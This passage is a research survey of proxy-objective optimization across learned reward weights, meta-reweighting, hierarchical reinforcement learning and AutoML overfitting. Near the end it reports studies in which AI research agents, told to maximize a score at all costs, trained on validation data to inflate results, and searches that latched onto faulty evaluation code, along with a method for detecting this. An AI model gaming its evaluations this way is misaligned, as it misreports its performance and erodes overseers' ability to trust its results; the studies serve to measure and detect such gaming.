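The experiments compare a learned combination of scores with a plain average of the same scores under reinforcement learning, a comparison missing from most work on fitted weights. In ALFWorld, the component scores were task success and the quality of the agent's steps early, midway and late in an attempt. On types of task not used in the search, policies trained on success alone completed 29.7% of tasks, those trained on the plain average 30.5%, and those trained on DERL's learned formula 65.0%.

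In mathematics, the reward components were a right answer, an answer in the required box, numbered steps, and the right answer appearing anywhere in the text. The plain average lowered accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 59.1% to 54.9%, presumably because it gave credit for formatting. DERL's formula reached 60.5%, slightly better than rewarding right answers alone. A learned formula therefore helps more when the main reward is too sparse for the model to learn much from. Cheng and colleagues didn't match the runs on KL divergence, so some of the gain over the average could come from different optimization pressure.

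Learning from past trials also seems to help. On the GSM8K benchmark, the final policy scored 79.2% with DERL, 77.2% when GPT-4o proposed the formulas, and 76.5% with random search. When the researchers reversed the formatting score so that it penalized correct formatting, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight.

It could do this because the validation score came from an exact check of success. If the check had instead accepted any text containing the right number, policies that listed many numbers would have scored well, and the proposer would have learned to write formulas that rewarded such lists. A better search for rewards would find such formulas sooner.

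### What a small clean dataset adds

Many targets have no exact check, but a developer may be able to verify a few examples carefully. *Meta-reweighting* uses these examples to set the weight of each item in a large, noisy dataset. The one-step rule applies here too, so an item gains weight if training on it would reduce the loss on the verified examples.

Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that the weights pass through three phases in very wide neural networks whose classes are well separated:

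1. Correctly labelled items rise to a weight of 1, and mislabelled ones fall to 0.
2. The weights stay there while the model learns to fit the clean examples.
3. Once the loss on the clean examples is nearly zero, it no longer gives a useful signal, and mislabelled items can regain weight.

In a small experiment on handwritten digits, the weights of mislabelled items drifted slightly away from zero late in training. A small clean set can therefore be very informative at first and nearly useless later. A developer could then freeze the weights or add new examples that the model still gets wrong.

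The same idea works for preference data. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) proves that, under ideal conditions, an outer loop with clean preferences makes DPO recover the policy it would have learned from clean data. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but a quarter of the recorded choices are flipped at random. A then wins only 65% of the recorded comparisons, which lowers its odds from 4 to 1 to about 1.86 to 1. To restore the original odds, the outer loop has to give choices for A about 2.15 times the weight of choices for B.

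Clean preference labels are expensive, so the method that Qu and colleagues tested doesn't use them. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back, and the outer loop favours weights that keep the model's preference between the two answers unchanged. This reportedly helped most when many labels were flipped at random. But a model that always prefers the longer answer will still prefer it after the prompt is translated, so the outer objective can't detect that bias. The theorem doesn't cover this case either, because it assumes clean labels.

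With enough trustworthy data, the outer loop can learn much more than a few weights. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) used it to train an entire reward model, judging each version by whether the resulting policies agreed with human preferences on several kinds of data. The method beat its baselines on 22 kinds of data held out from training. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) learns how much weight to give each dataset when training a reward model. It uses several validation sets to avoid relying on any single one, but this produces a range of tradeoffs, and someone still has to choose among them.

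### Can a handful of weights overfit?

An outer loop with only three or four weights is partly protected from sampling error, the luck involved in measuring the outer objective on a limited set of examples. Suppose a search compares 128 formulas on 1,000 validation problems, and every resulting policy has a true success rate of 60%. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. If the errors are independent, the winner will look about 4 points better than it is. With only a few weights, many settings produce nearly the same policy, so there are fewer independent chances to get lucky. Using 100,000 validation problems would also reduce the overstatement, to about 0.4 points.

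Neither remedy corrects bias. In the toy case, the outer loop learns only one number, the ratio of two weights. If the outer objective is c + 1.5t, more data makes the estimate of that ratio more precise, but it still converges to 1.5, which is the wrong value.

Having few weights limits which biases in the outer objective can do damage, because the outer loop can only shift training among the existing rewards. If the outer objective favoured a confident tone but none of the rewards did, changing their weights would do little to make the model sound more confident. This protection is weak when the rewards and the outer objective come from similar models, since they are likely to favour the same things.

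Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, found a failure in training where the outer loop learned only the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99 but only 0.6% with 0.95. The outer objective was supposed to use a high discount factor, but existing methods computed it with estimates of future reward from the inner loop, which used a lower one. Those estimates gave too little weight to later rewards, so the outer loop favoured short-sighted policies and lowered the discount factor when it should have raised it.

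In a simple test environment, two standard methods failed completely even when Bonnet and colleagues supplied the true value function instead of a learned estimate, which ruled out estimation error as the cause. Both succeeded once the outer objective had its own value function, calculated with the right discount factor. In the game Snake, agents eventually reached the maximum score with or without this correction, but they learned faster with it.

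## What does hierarchical reinforcement learning show about goals set by a higher level?

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task over time, whereas the layers described so far all score the same piece of behaviour or change how its scores combine. A high-level policy picks a subgoal every few steps, such as a place for a robot to reach, and a low-level policy chooses the movements in between. The high-level policy learns from the task reward. The low-level policy usually gets a separate *subgoal reward* for reaching the subgoal, and this reward is a proxy for the task reward.

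This arrangement is still common. In *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues, 2026), for example, the low level is penalized in proportion to its distance from the subgoal, and the high level receives the task reward collected before it picks the next subgoal.

### When every part is optimal and the whole is not

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two standards for a task that a designer has split into subtasks:

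- A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the most total reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy.
- A policy is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best one by that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a goal in the next one, and it loses 1 point for each step. The near door is 3 steps from the robot and 12 from the goal, while the far door is 5 steps from the robot and 6 from the goal. If the first subtask rewards leaving the room quickly, the robot takes the near door and needs 15 steps instead of 11. This policy is recursively optimal, since the robot leaves the room as fast as possible and then takes the shortest path from the door. More training wouldn't help, because changing how the robot does either subtask wouldn't raise that subtask's reward.

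Dietterich describes a similar maze and a way to fix the problem, which is to add the value of the rest of the task to the reward for each exit. In the example, the near door would get −12 and the far door −6, for totals of −15 and −11, so the robot would take the far door. The values don't have to be exact, because from this starting point any gap of more than 2 points in the far door's favour is enough. But too large a gap would cause mistakes from other starting points. If the robot started 1 step from the near door and 8 from the far one, the near door would be better (13 steps against 14), but a gap of more than 7 points would send the robot to the far door.

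These values are hard to set because they depend on the rest of the task. Dietterich aims for recursive optimality so that a robot can learn each subtask without regard to context and reuse it elsewhere. An earlier algorithm by Dean and Lin starts with guesses for the exit values, solves the whole hierarchy, updates the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it isn't always faster than solving the undivided task. In practice, Dietterich set the rewards by hand, giving 0 for acceptable endings and a penalty such as −100 for the rest.

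Rewards set by hand can fail badly. Suppose the second room's subtask counts either reaching the goal or leaving the room as a success. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the first room, where the first subtask sends it out again. The robot loops forever, even though both subtasks succeed every time. Dietterich fixes this by counting only reaching the goal as a success.

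### How a high level can correct poor subgoals

In the two-door example, the high level had only one way to leave the room. Dietterich suggests offering several versions of a subtask that differ only in their rewards and letting the learning algorithm choose among them. With a separate subtask for each door, a high level trained to minimize the total number of steps would try both and learn to choose the far one, even though each subtask's reward would be as narrow as before.

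HIRO, a method from *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018), gives the high level a much wider choice. It controls a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. A subgoal is a desired change in the positions of the ant's body and limbs, and the low level's reward at each step is

subgoal reward = −(distance between the new position and the requested one)

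The high level is trained on the task reward, so it can learn to compensate for the low level's errors. If the ant covers only 70% of any distance requested, the high level can learn to request 10 metres when the task calls for 7. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats a goal as a label for the behaviour it produces. A goal is useful if that behaviour earns task reward, whether or not the ant reaches the goal.

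This kind of correction works only if some available goal produces good behaviour and the task reward reflects the harm from bad behaviour. If a robot knocks over vases on its way to each subgoal and the task reward doesn't account for vases, nothing in that reward leads the high level to choose another route. If the task reward is flawed, the high level will learn to set subgoals that exploit the flaw, just as an outer loop exploits a flawed outer objective.

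### Goals that leave out needed information

A higher level can't direct behavior that its goals don't describe. If goals specify only an east–west position, for example, the higher level can't use them to direct the robot north.

Nachum, Gu and colleagues put a limit on this loss. In the simplest version, the high level picks a goal at every step. Suppose that for every possible action, some goal leads to nearly the same distribution of next states, with a difference of at most ε. Then

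loss in total reward ≤ ε × 2γR / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and R is the largest possible reward for one step. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the limit is 19,800ε. Total reward can't differ by more than 200 between any two policies, so the guarantee is informative only when ε is below about 0.01. The main use of the result is to suggest what a learned set of goals should preserve, which is the effects of actions and not every detail of the scene.

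HIRO avoids the problem by using the ant's positions directly. When Nachum, Lee and colleagues replaced them with goals in a learned representation, as in an earlier method, success on three navigation tasks fell from 99%, 92% and 66% to zero. They emphasize that direct positions give the low level a useful reward from the start, before the ant has earned any task reward, so missing information may not be the main reason for the drop. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a method that learns a probability distribution over possible representations, and reports better results than earlier methods, including in environments with random elements.

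### A low level that keeps changing

The high level's corrections can go out of date. If the high level has learned to request 10 metres to move the ant 7, the ant will overshoot once the low level learns to cover the full distance. HIRO also learns from stored experience, which may still contain many records of the ant moving 7 metres after a request for 10.

HIRO deals with this by relabelling the goals in old records. It considers the original goal, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random goals near that change. It keeps the goal that would make the current low level most likely to repeat the recorded actions. In the example, the record would now pair the 7-metre movement with a goal of about 7 metres.

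Without relabelling, the ant did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two where it had to push a block out of its way or into a chasm so that it could cross. Nachum, Lee and colleagues also tried training the low level first, then freezing it. This worked better for gathering apples, where the ant needs similar movements throughout, but worse on the harder navigation tasks, where different stages need different movements.

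Another fix replaces the old goal with the state that the ant reached. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) points out that this makes the record consistent with the old low level, but that the current low level may respond differently to the same goal.

### Training every level on the task reward

A developer could remove the subgoal proxy. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) did this in *The Option-Critic Architecture* using *options*, which are low-level policies with their own rules for when to stop. They trained the options' actions and stopping rules on the total task reward. They object that subgoal methods ignore how a change to one option affects the overall objective.

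The stopping rule makes an option more likely to end when its advantage is negative, meaning that the value of continuing with it is lower than the expected value of choosing again. In a grid of four connected rooms, the learned options tended to stop near doorways, although nobody had named doorways as subgoals. When the researchers moved the goal, the agent recovered faster than agents without options.

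However, learned options often *collapse*. Nachum, Lee and colleagues describe two forms of collapse, in which either options stop after every step or a single option runs for the whole episode. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that single actions are enough to solve these tasks optimally, so the task reward doesn't favor longer options. The stopping rule can make this worse. If the agent always switches to the option with the highest estimated value, the current option can at best tie with it, so its advantage is never positive and training never makes it more likely to continue.

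*When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) uses a *deliberation cost*, a penalty for switching options, to discourage switching too often. Suppose the current option is worth 9.8 and the best alternative is worth 10. The current option's advantage is −0.2, which favours stopping, but adding a deliberation cost of 0.5 raises it to +0.3, which favours continuing. Too high a deliberation cost would encourage a single option to run throughout.

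Collapse wastes the hierarchy but doesn't necessarily reduce the task reward, so it isn't in itself a Goodhart failure. Removing subgoal rewards can also make learning much harder. Nachum, Lee and colleagues tried several versions of option-critic on the ant tasks, and none worked reasonably well. The researchers suggest that the task reward gave too little guidance for learning to walk. A subgoal reward can teach the ant to walk long before it first reaches the target.

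### Is the benefit mostly exploration?

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, studied four tasks in which an ant had to navigate or push blocks. Hierarchical agents did well on these tasks, while ordinary agents made almost no progress. To find out why, they trained an ordinary agent on a mixture of its own experience (70%) and a hierarchical agent's (30%). With rewards summed over three steps at a time, it nearly matched the hierarchical agent, with only a slight drop on one task. The hierarchy therefore helped mainly by gathering useful experience.

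They then replaced the hierarchy with simpler ways of exploring. In the first, called Explore & Exploit, one agent practised reaching random positions and another learned from the task reward. The two took turns controlling the ant and shared their experience. In the second, five agents trained on the task reward took turns controlling the ant. Each method matched the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks.

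These results suggest a way to use subgoal rewards with less risk. In Explore & Exploit, the agent that learns the task never optimizes a subgoal reward, so a flawed one could give it less useful experience but wouldn't change what it is trained to maximize. Nachum, Tang and colleagues didn't test flawed subgoals, though. They used the ant's coordinates as goals, which suited all four tasks. They also caution that hierarchy may offer other benefits when an agent must transfer skills between tasks.

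### Writing a separate reward for each level

Designers often care how an agent does a task as well as whether it finishes. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to turn such preferences into reward code. The high-level reward can depend on the current state, the chosen subtask and the previous subtask, while the low-level reward can depend on the state, the subtask and the action. In a simulated rescue, the high-level preference was to deliver all supplies of one type before starting another, and the low-level preference was to avoid dangerous areas while carrying them.

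The comparison was with a *flat* reward, which depends only on the state and action. Each kind of reward was added to the existing task and subgoal rewards to train two-level agents. The table shows how often these agents got the highest possible total score.

| Task | No added reward | Flat reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Moving apples and eggs | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
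| Making a salad | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

For the designed rewards, these figures include only agents that completed the task. Thirty people also rated videos of the agents on a five-point scale. The average overall rating in the rescue task was 4.64 with separate rewards and 3.46 with flat ones.

Part of the advantage comes from extra information. In the first two tasks, a flat reward could not fully express a preference about order unless the previous subtask was added to the state. In the salad task, a flat reward could express the preference, but only one of GPT-4o's flat rewards did so correctly. Separate rewards were easier to write because the code could refer to a subtask such as "chop onion" instead of identifying it from coordinates.

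In the egg task, a badly written reward backfired. The agent was supposed to keep away from a stool while fetching or delivering an egg, but the flat rewards penalized it for being near the stool only when it picked up or put down an object. Agents trained with these rewards scored −35.2 for avoiding the stool, worse than the −23.4 with no added reward. Separate rewards raised the score to −3.8. Hierarchy can therefore help a designer write a better proxy, but the experiment doesn't show how well that proxy holds up under stronger optimization.

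### Credit that depends on the level above

In *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)*, Garg, Yang-Smith and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to find software bugs. One picks a file, the next picks a function in that file, and the last picks a line in that function. One version of the reward applies gating to these successive decisions, so the function model earns credit only if the file is right, and the line model only if both the file and the function are right.

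The drawback is that the lower levels seldom receive a reward. On the Java test set, the file model's first choice was right 36.6% of the time, and the best-performing system's function model was right 54.5% of the time when given the correct file. At those rates, the line model could receive a reward in only about 20% of cases, compared with 7% for Python.

Garg and colleagues got their main results by training each model separately. They supplied the correct file and function and rewarded each model only for its own choice. The table compares four training methods, all tested by giving every model the correct answers from the levels above. The score is the average of 1/rank for the first correct answer, so 1 is perfect.

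| Training | Function, Java | Function, Python | Line, Java | Line, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels together, gated credit | 0.536 | 0.248 | 0.403 | 0.279 |
| Separately, then together with gated credit | 0.525 | 0.261 | 0.400 | 0.268 |
| One at a time, using the frozen level above | 0.638 | 0.382 | 0.353 | 0.290 |
| Separately, with correct answers supplied | 0.630 | 0.429 | 0.386 | 0.277 |

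Training the models separately clearly helped with functions but not consistently with lines. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gating, because joint training also exposes each model to mistakes from a level that is still changing. Even with separate training, one level's mistakes still affect the next when the models are used together. For Python, the function model's first choice was right 32.1% of the time when it was given the correct file, but only 19.6% when it relied on the file model.

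The rewards came from known bug locations, so the models had no judge to fool.

### Game score against the manual's goals

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring Goodhart failure. In the video game Seaquest, a player commands a submarine and scores points for shooting enemies, while the manual describes rescuing divers as a goal. The paper treated the game score as a proxy and progress on the manual's goals as a measure of the target.

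NEXUS has separate skills for fighting, rescuing divers and surfacing for air. A language model wrote each skill's reward using the manual, and the researchers checked and adjusted the code. A higher level picks a skill at every step. Depending on the version, it learns from the game score, follows written rules, or uses rules to narrow the options before making a learned choice. NEXUS beat the comparison agents on both game score and divers rescued.

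The comparison agents, which included a hierarchy without separate skill rewards, mostly learned to shoot enemies. This suggests that the improvement came more from the information in the manual than from having two levels, and Emunds and colleagues also credit that information. The lower-level rewards were closer to the target than the game score was, so they could improve the result even when the high level learned only from the score.

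None of the hierarchical experiments described here, including NEXUS, provides a hierarchical version of Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves. To get one, researchers could train a low level progressively harder on a flawed subgoal reward while tracking the true task reward, first with a fixed high level and then with one that keeps learning. The difference in true reward between the two would show how much a high level can correct for the flawed subgoal reward by continuing to learn.

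These experiments also used mazes, simulated robots, games and small code-ranking models, where a program can usually check whether the agent has reached a subgoal. A language-model agent might have a subgoal such as "find the relevant evidence", which a judge would have to score. The agent could then learn to produce evidence that only looks relevant. The higher level could learn to stop setting that subgoal only if this behavior lowered the task reward.

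## What does automated machine learning show about overfitting one level up?

Automated machine learning provides unusually good measurements of one search running on top of another, because researchers can check the result against fresh, correctly labelled data. Ordinary training fits a model's parameters to training data. An outer search then picks the *hyperparameters*, settings that training doesn't change, such as the learning rate or the depth of a decision tree. It may also choose between kinds of model or set the weights of an ensemble. The search keeps whatever scores best on a *validation set*, labelled examples that the models didn't train on.

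Automated machine learning has the same two loops as learning reward weights during training. Its outer objective is the validation score, a proxy for performance on unseen data.

### Overtuning and meta-overfitting

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish two ways in which this proxy can mislead. At any point in a search, the *incumbent* is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. For the current incumbent,

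- meta-overfitting = its test error − its validation error
- overtuning = its test error − the lowest test error of any incumbent so far

Test error here means the expected error on new data, which researchers estimate with a separate test set.

Suppose a search has three incumbents in turn, with validation errors of 20%, 17% and 15% and test errors of 22%, 18% and 19%. At the end, meta-overfitting is 4 points, the gap between the third incumbent's test and validation errors. Overtuning is 1 point, because the third incumbent's test error is 1 point higher than the second's. If the third had a test error of 17%, meta-overfitting would be 2 points and overtuning would be zero. Meta-overfitting is like the optimizer's curse, an inflated score that may do no harm, while overtuning is like overoptimization, where further search makes the true result worse.

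Schneider and colleagues also define *relative overtuning*, which is overtuning divided by the largest improvement in test error that any incumbent made over the first configuration. In the example, it is 1/4, so the search lost a quarter of its largest gain. They call a value above 1 severe because the search then ends with a worse configuration than it started with.

They reanalysed seven published collections of searches, leaving out the 38.5% of runs with almost no improvement to lose. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and about 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. About 10% had severe overtuning. The lowest of several measured test errors is partly due to luck, so these figures may overstate small amounts of overtuning. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs overtuned and more than 15% did so severely.

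Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 random searches, each trying 500 configurations on a two-class problem, to see which choices affected overtuning. Among validation methods, using a single held-out fifth of the data was the riskiest. Five-fold cross-validation, which validates on each fifth of the data in turn, cut the odds of overtuning by 38% when repeated five times with different splits. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut them by 47%. The type of model mattered more. CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, had five times the odds of a simple linear model. The odds roughly doubled during a search and then levelled off.

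Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, overtuned slightly more often than random search, but when it did, the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. So a more capable search isn't necessarily more dangerous when the errors in the score are sampling noise.

One result shows why the two definitions need to be kept separate. With a single held-out set and one particular performance measure, drawing a new split for every configuration increased meta-overfitting by 0.055, meaning the winner's score was more inflated. But no single lucky split could skew the whole search, which ended with a configuration about 0.006 closer to the best one it had tried.

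Cawley and Talbot pointed out in 2010 that a validation score has variance as well as bias, so optimizing it also selects for luck. Bertran, Roth and Wu report in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) that Cawley and Talbot found the damage could be as large as the differences in performance between learning algorithms. In Cawley and Talbot's synthetic data, validation performance improved while test performance got worse, but Schneider and colleagues consider their evidence from real data more limited.

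### How errors leak between layers

Stacking, in which an upper model learns to combine the predictions of base models, is the closest analogue of a learned reward aggregator. The upper model can easily learn to rely on the wrong base model. Suppose one base model has memorized its training examples, so it is correct on all of them but on only 60% of new ones, while another is correct on 80% of both. If the upper model learns from predictions on those same training examples, it will rely entirely on the first model and be correct on only 60% of new examples.

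The usual remedy is to train the upper model on *out-of-fold predictions*. Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *AutoGluon-Tabular*, describe how their automated system does this:

1. It splits the training data into k parts.
2. It trains k copies of each base model, leaving a different part out each time.
3. Each copy predicts the labels of the part it didn't see.
4. The upper model learns from these predictions.

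In the example, the upper model would now see accuracies of about 60% and 80%, and would favour the second base model.

A little leakage can remain because some training methods stop when the error on the left-out part stops falling, so the labels in that part influence the copy that predicts them. Its predictions then look slightly too good, and an upper model that learns from them may overfit more. Erickson and colleagues warn that each further layer can make this worse. They reduce the problem by repeating the procedure on different random splits and averaging the predictions.

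*Stacking and stability* (2019) proves that a stack's stability, a measure of how little its results depend on individual training examples, is a product of the stability of the base models and that of the combiner. A combiner that reacts strongly to small changes in the data can therefore worsen the instability of the base models.

Despite these risks, stacking helped AutoGluon considerably. Erickson and colleagues removed components one after another and measured the average loss on 39 datasets, scaled from 0 to 1. The full system had a loss of 0.17. Removing the repeated splits raised it to 0.22, and removing multi-layer stacking as well raised it to 0.52.

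Unlike most reward aggregators, AutoGluon's upper models receive the original data along with the lower models' predictions, so they can learn when a prediction doesn't fit the evidence. An aggregator that receives only judges' scores can't make that check.

Even with this advantage, developers rarely build deep stacks. *PSEO* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AutoGluon's highest-quality mode stops at two layers. Another system, LightAutoML, uses a second layer only for problems with more than two classes, the only case where its developers saw consistent gains. AWS recommends one to three stacking levels in its AutoGluon documentation.

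Xu and colleagues identify overfitting as one of two problems with deeper stacks, especially when an upper model relies on whichever lower model best fits the training labels. To address this, they randomly hide lower models' predictions during training, each with a probability proportional to 1/loss. If the best-fitting model is hidden 40% of the time, a model with twice its loss is hidden 20% of the time.

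The other problem is that bad predictions in one layer can worsen the next layer's predictions. If a model does worse on the validation set than its counterpart in the layer below, the system uses the counterpart's predictions instead. This stops some errors from spreading, but it also adds comparisons on a validation set that the system already uses to choose the number of layers. With both remedies and a search over other settings, the method had the best average rank among 16 methods on 80 datasets.

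### A direct test of one more layer

Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether a third layer helps. The first layer had 11 forecasting models, and the second had various rules for combining their forecasts. The third combined 14 of those rules, using weights fitted to later data that had not yet been used to fit the second layer. The table gives average error on 50 datasets relative to taking the median forecast, so lower is better. For each type of rule, it shows the version with the best average rank.

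| Method | Forecasting a range | Forecasting one value |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 11 forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Best single model on validation data | 1.001 | 1.026 |
| Linear combination | 0.947 | 0.975 |
| Nonlinear combination | 1.011 | 1.033 |
| Best combining rule on validation data | 0.973 | 0.967 |
| Third layer over the combining rules | 0.945 | 0.954 |

The third layer did best in both columns, but only slightly better than a linear combination when forecasting a range. It also typically took 721 seconds to train, against 11. On average, nonlinear rules did worse than the plain median, but the third layer still gave weight to one of them because that rule did well on particular datasets.

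The third layer was less reliable when the rules below it varied widely in quality. On 39 datasets, most second-layer rules performed within 20% of the best method, and the third layer usually came first or second. On the other 11, the third layer tended to do worse. Bosch and colleagues suspect it needed more validation data, since they fitted it to only one period. An upper layer may therefore be least reliable when the choice between lower-layer rules matters most.

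### When learned weights lost to greedy selection

In *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML*, Purucker and Beel (2023) compared two ways of fitting ensemble weights on 71 classification datasets. The simpler one, greedy ensemble selection, starts with an empty list and adds whichever model most improves the ensemble's validation score. It does this 50 times and can add the same model repeatedly, so a model added ten times gets a weight of 0.2.

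The alternative was CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimizer that tries many sets of weights and moves its search towards the better ones. Its weights could take any value, including negative ones. Both methods had the same number of validation checks. The table shows the average rank of CMA-ES when compared with greedy selection and the best single model, where 1 is best and 3 is worst. The last two columns are for a version that Purucker and Beel modified to reduce overfitting.

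| Performance measure and task | Free weights, validation | Free weights, test | Constrained weights, validation | Constrained weights, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, two classes | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.74 | 1.78 |
| Balanced accuracy, more classes | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.73 | 1.78 |
| ROC AUC, two classes | 1.02 | 1.83 | 1.63 | 1.70 |
| ROC AUC, more classes | 1.42 | 2.12 | 1.50 | 1.57 |

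Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across classes. The free weights scored best on this measure on both validation and test data. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. On ROC AUC, the free weights scored best on validation data, but greedy selection did better on test data. CMA-ES had ranked first in validation on almost every two-class dataset, so its validation results did not indicate that it would fall behind on test data.

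Purucker and Beel fixed this by making the weights resemble those of greedy selection. Before each validation check, they made all the weights positive, scaled them to sum to 1, and rounded them to multiples of 1/50. Small weights became zero, so the average ensemble used 6.3 models instead of 12.9. On ROC AUC, the constrained weights did about as well as greedy selection.

Making the weights positive and scaling them may account for much of the benefit, since a version without the rounding did not perform significantly differently. But on balanced accuracy, where the free weights hadn't overfitted, the constrained weights did worse. A developer therefore needs fresh labelled data to find out whether constraints help.

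### Why reuse often does little harm

Developers may compare thousands of configurations on one validation set, but theory suggests that the resulting error often grows slowly. Bertran and colleagues give a standard bound for error rates. Suppose a search can end in at most M models, in a list that doesn't depend on the n validation examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list satisfies

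|validation error − true error| ≤ √(log(2M/δ) / 2n)

For one model, 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.9 percentage points. Greedy selection that weights 13 fixed models in steps of 1/50 can produce about 2.2 trillion sets of weights, but the bound rises only to 5.7 points.

The protection is weaker when a method combines many models based on their validation results. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that selecting models for an ensemble this way can bias the validation score by as much as √(k/n), where k is the number of models.

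Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on a two-class problem with 10,000 validation examples. The best one will score about 1.6 points above chance on those examples. Now reverse the answers of every model that scored below 50%, and take a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote will score about 10 points above chance on the same examples, but it will still do no better than chance on new data. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to decide which models to reverse, so M in the bound is enormous. Learning a weight for each judge from validation results carries the same risk if there are many judges and few labelled examples.

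*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that the standard guarantee becomes exponentially worse in the number of checks when each new model can depend on earlier results. Cross-validation doesn't necessarily help. In an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), an analyst used held-out data to choose variables and again to test the resulting classifier, which led to overfitting. Limiting how much each check revealed about the held-out data prevented this.

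In practice, the worst case seems to be rare. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, shows entrants their scores on one test set during a contest and uses another for the final ranking. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited these contests as clear evidence of overfitting from reusing a test set. But Bertran and colleagues report that in 2019 Roelofs and colleagues compared rankings on the two test sets in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

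One possible reason is that competing models tend to make similar predictions, so there are fewer distinct candidates than entries. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) offers another, that overfitting is harder when a problem has many classes.

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the new tests, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. The drop may therefore have come more from a small unintended change in the data than from years of reusing the old tests.

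### Gaps in the scores of AI research agents

AI research agents run the outer search themselves by writing code, training models and using the scores to decide what to try next. MLE-bench tests them on past Kaggle competitions. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several agents for 24 hours on 22 of these competitions. One agent's validation results kept improving, while the share of competitions in which it would have won a medal levelled off and then fell slightly.

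The agents submitted whichever solution had the best validation score. Choosing by test score instead would have raised their medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gain overstates the harm from a misleading validation score, because the best of many test scores is partly luck too.

For two of the agents, using test scores only to choose the final solution worked as well as using them throughout the search. These agents had usually found good solutions but failed to select them. Toledo and colleagues also found that submitting the three solutions with the best validation scores and counting only the best result recovered about 10 points.

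A later study with several of the same researchers suggests that much of the decline came from inconsistent scoring. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 MLE-bench competitions. When agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores, their average percentile among human entrants was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. The researchers then fixed the splits, hid the validation labels and scored every solution outside the agents' workspace. The averages rose to 71.8 and 76.0, so performance no longer declined between 24 and 72 hours.

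The new system searched with one validation set and chose the final solution with another. Choosing with the search set instead made little difference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorized the validation data. But they changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much each one helped. "Noise" also includes faulty evaluation code that gave perfect scores. A search that finds such code will keep selecting it, which is more like exploiting a flawed evaluator than getting an unlucky validation split.

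Bertran and colleagues tested the reuse of validation data more directly with agents based on Claude Opus. On eight datasets, including one for training reward models, the agents received validation scores but couldn't see the validation examples. Their validation and test results stayed close over up to several hundred attempts. The agents did just as well when they were told only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best.

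The results changed when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximize the score at all costs. Some of these tests also used smaller validation sets or wrong labels to make overfitting easier. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent set a new best score, the validation result was more than 10% better than the test result. In many cases, the agents had trained on the validation data.

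Bertran and colleagues could detect this by summarizing an agent's method in at most 128 tokens, which is enough to describe a good training method but too short to contain a memorized validation set. They then asked a fresh agent to reproduce the method without the validation data. The fresh agent fell short in all 38 cases, and in only 6 of the other 64.

### What carries over to learned rewards

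Much of this reassurance depends on the model having no control over its validation set. Each configuration is scored on the same examples, which usually come from the same source as the test set and have mostly correct labels. If nobody has used the validation set to choose a configuration, each configuration's validation error is right on average, and more examples make it more precise.

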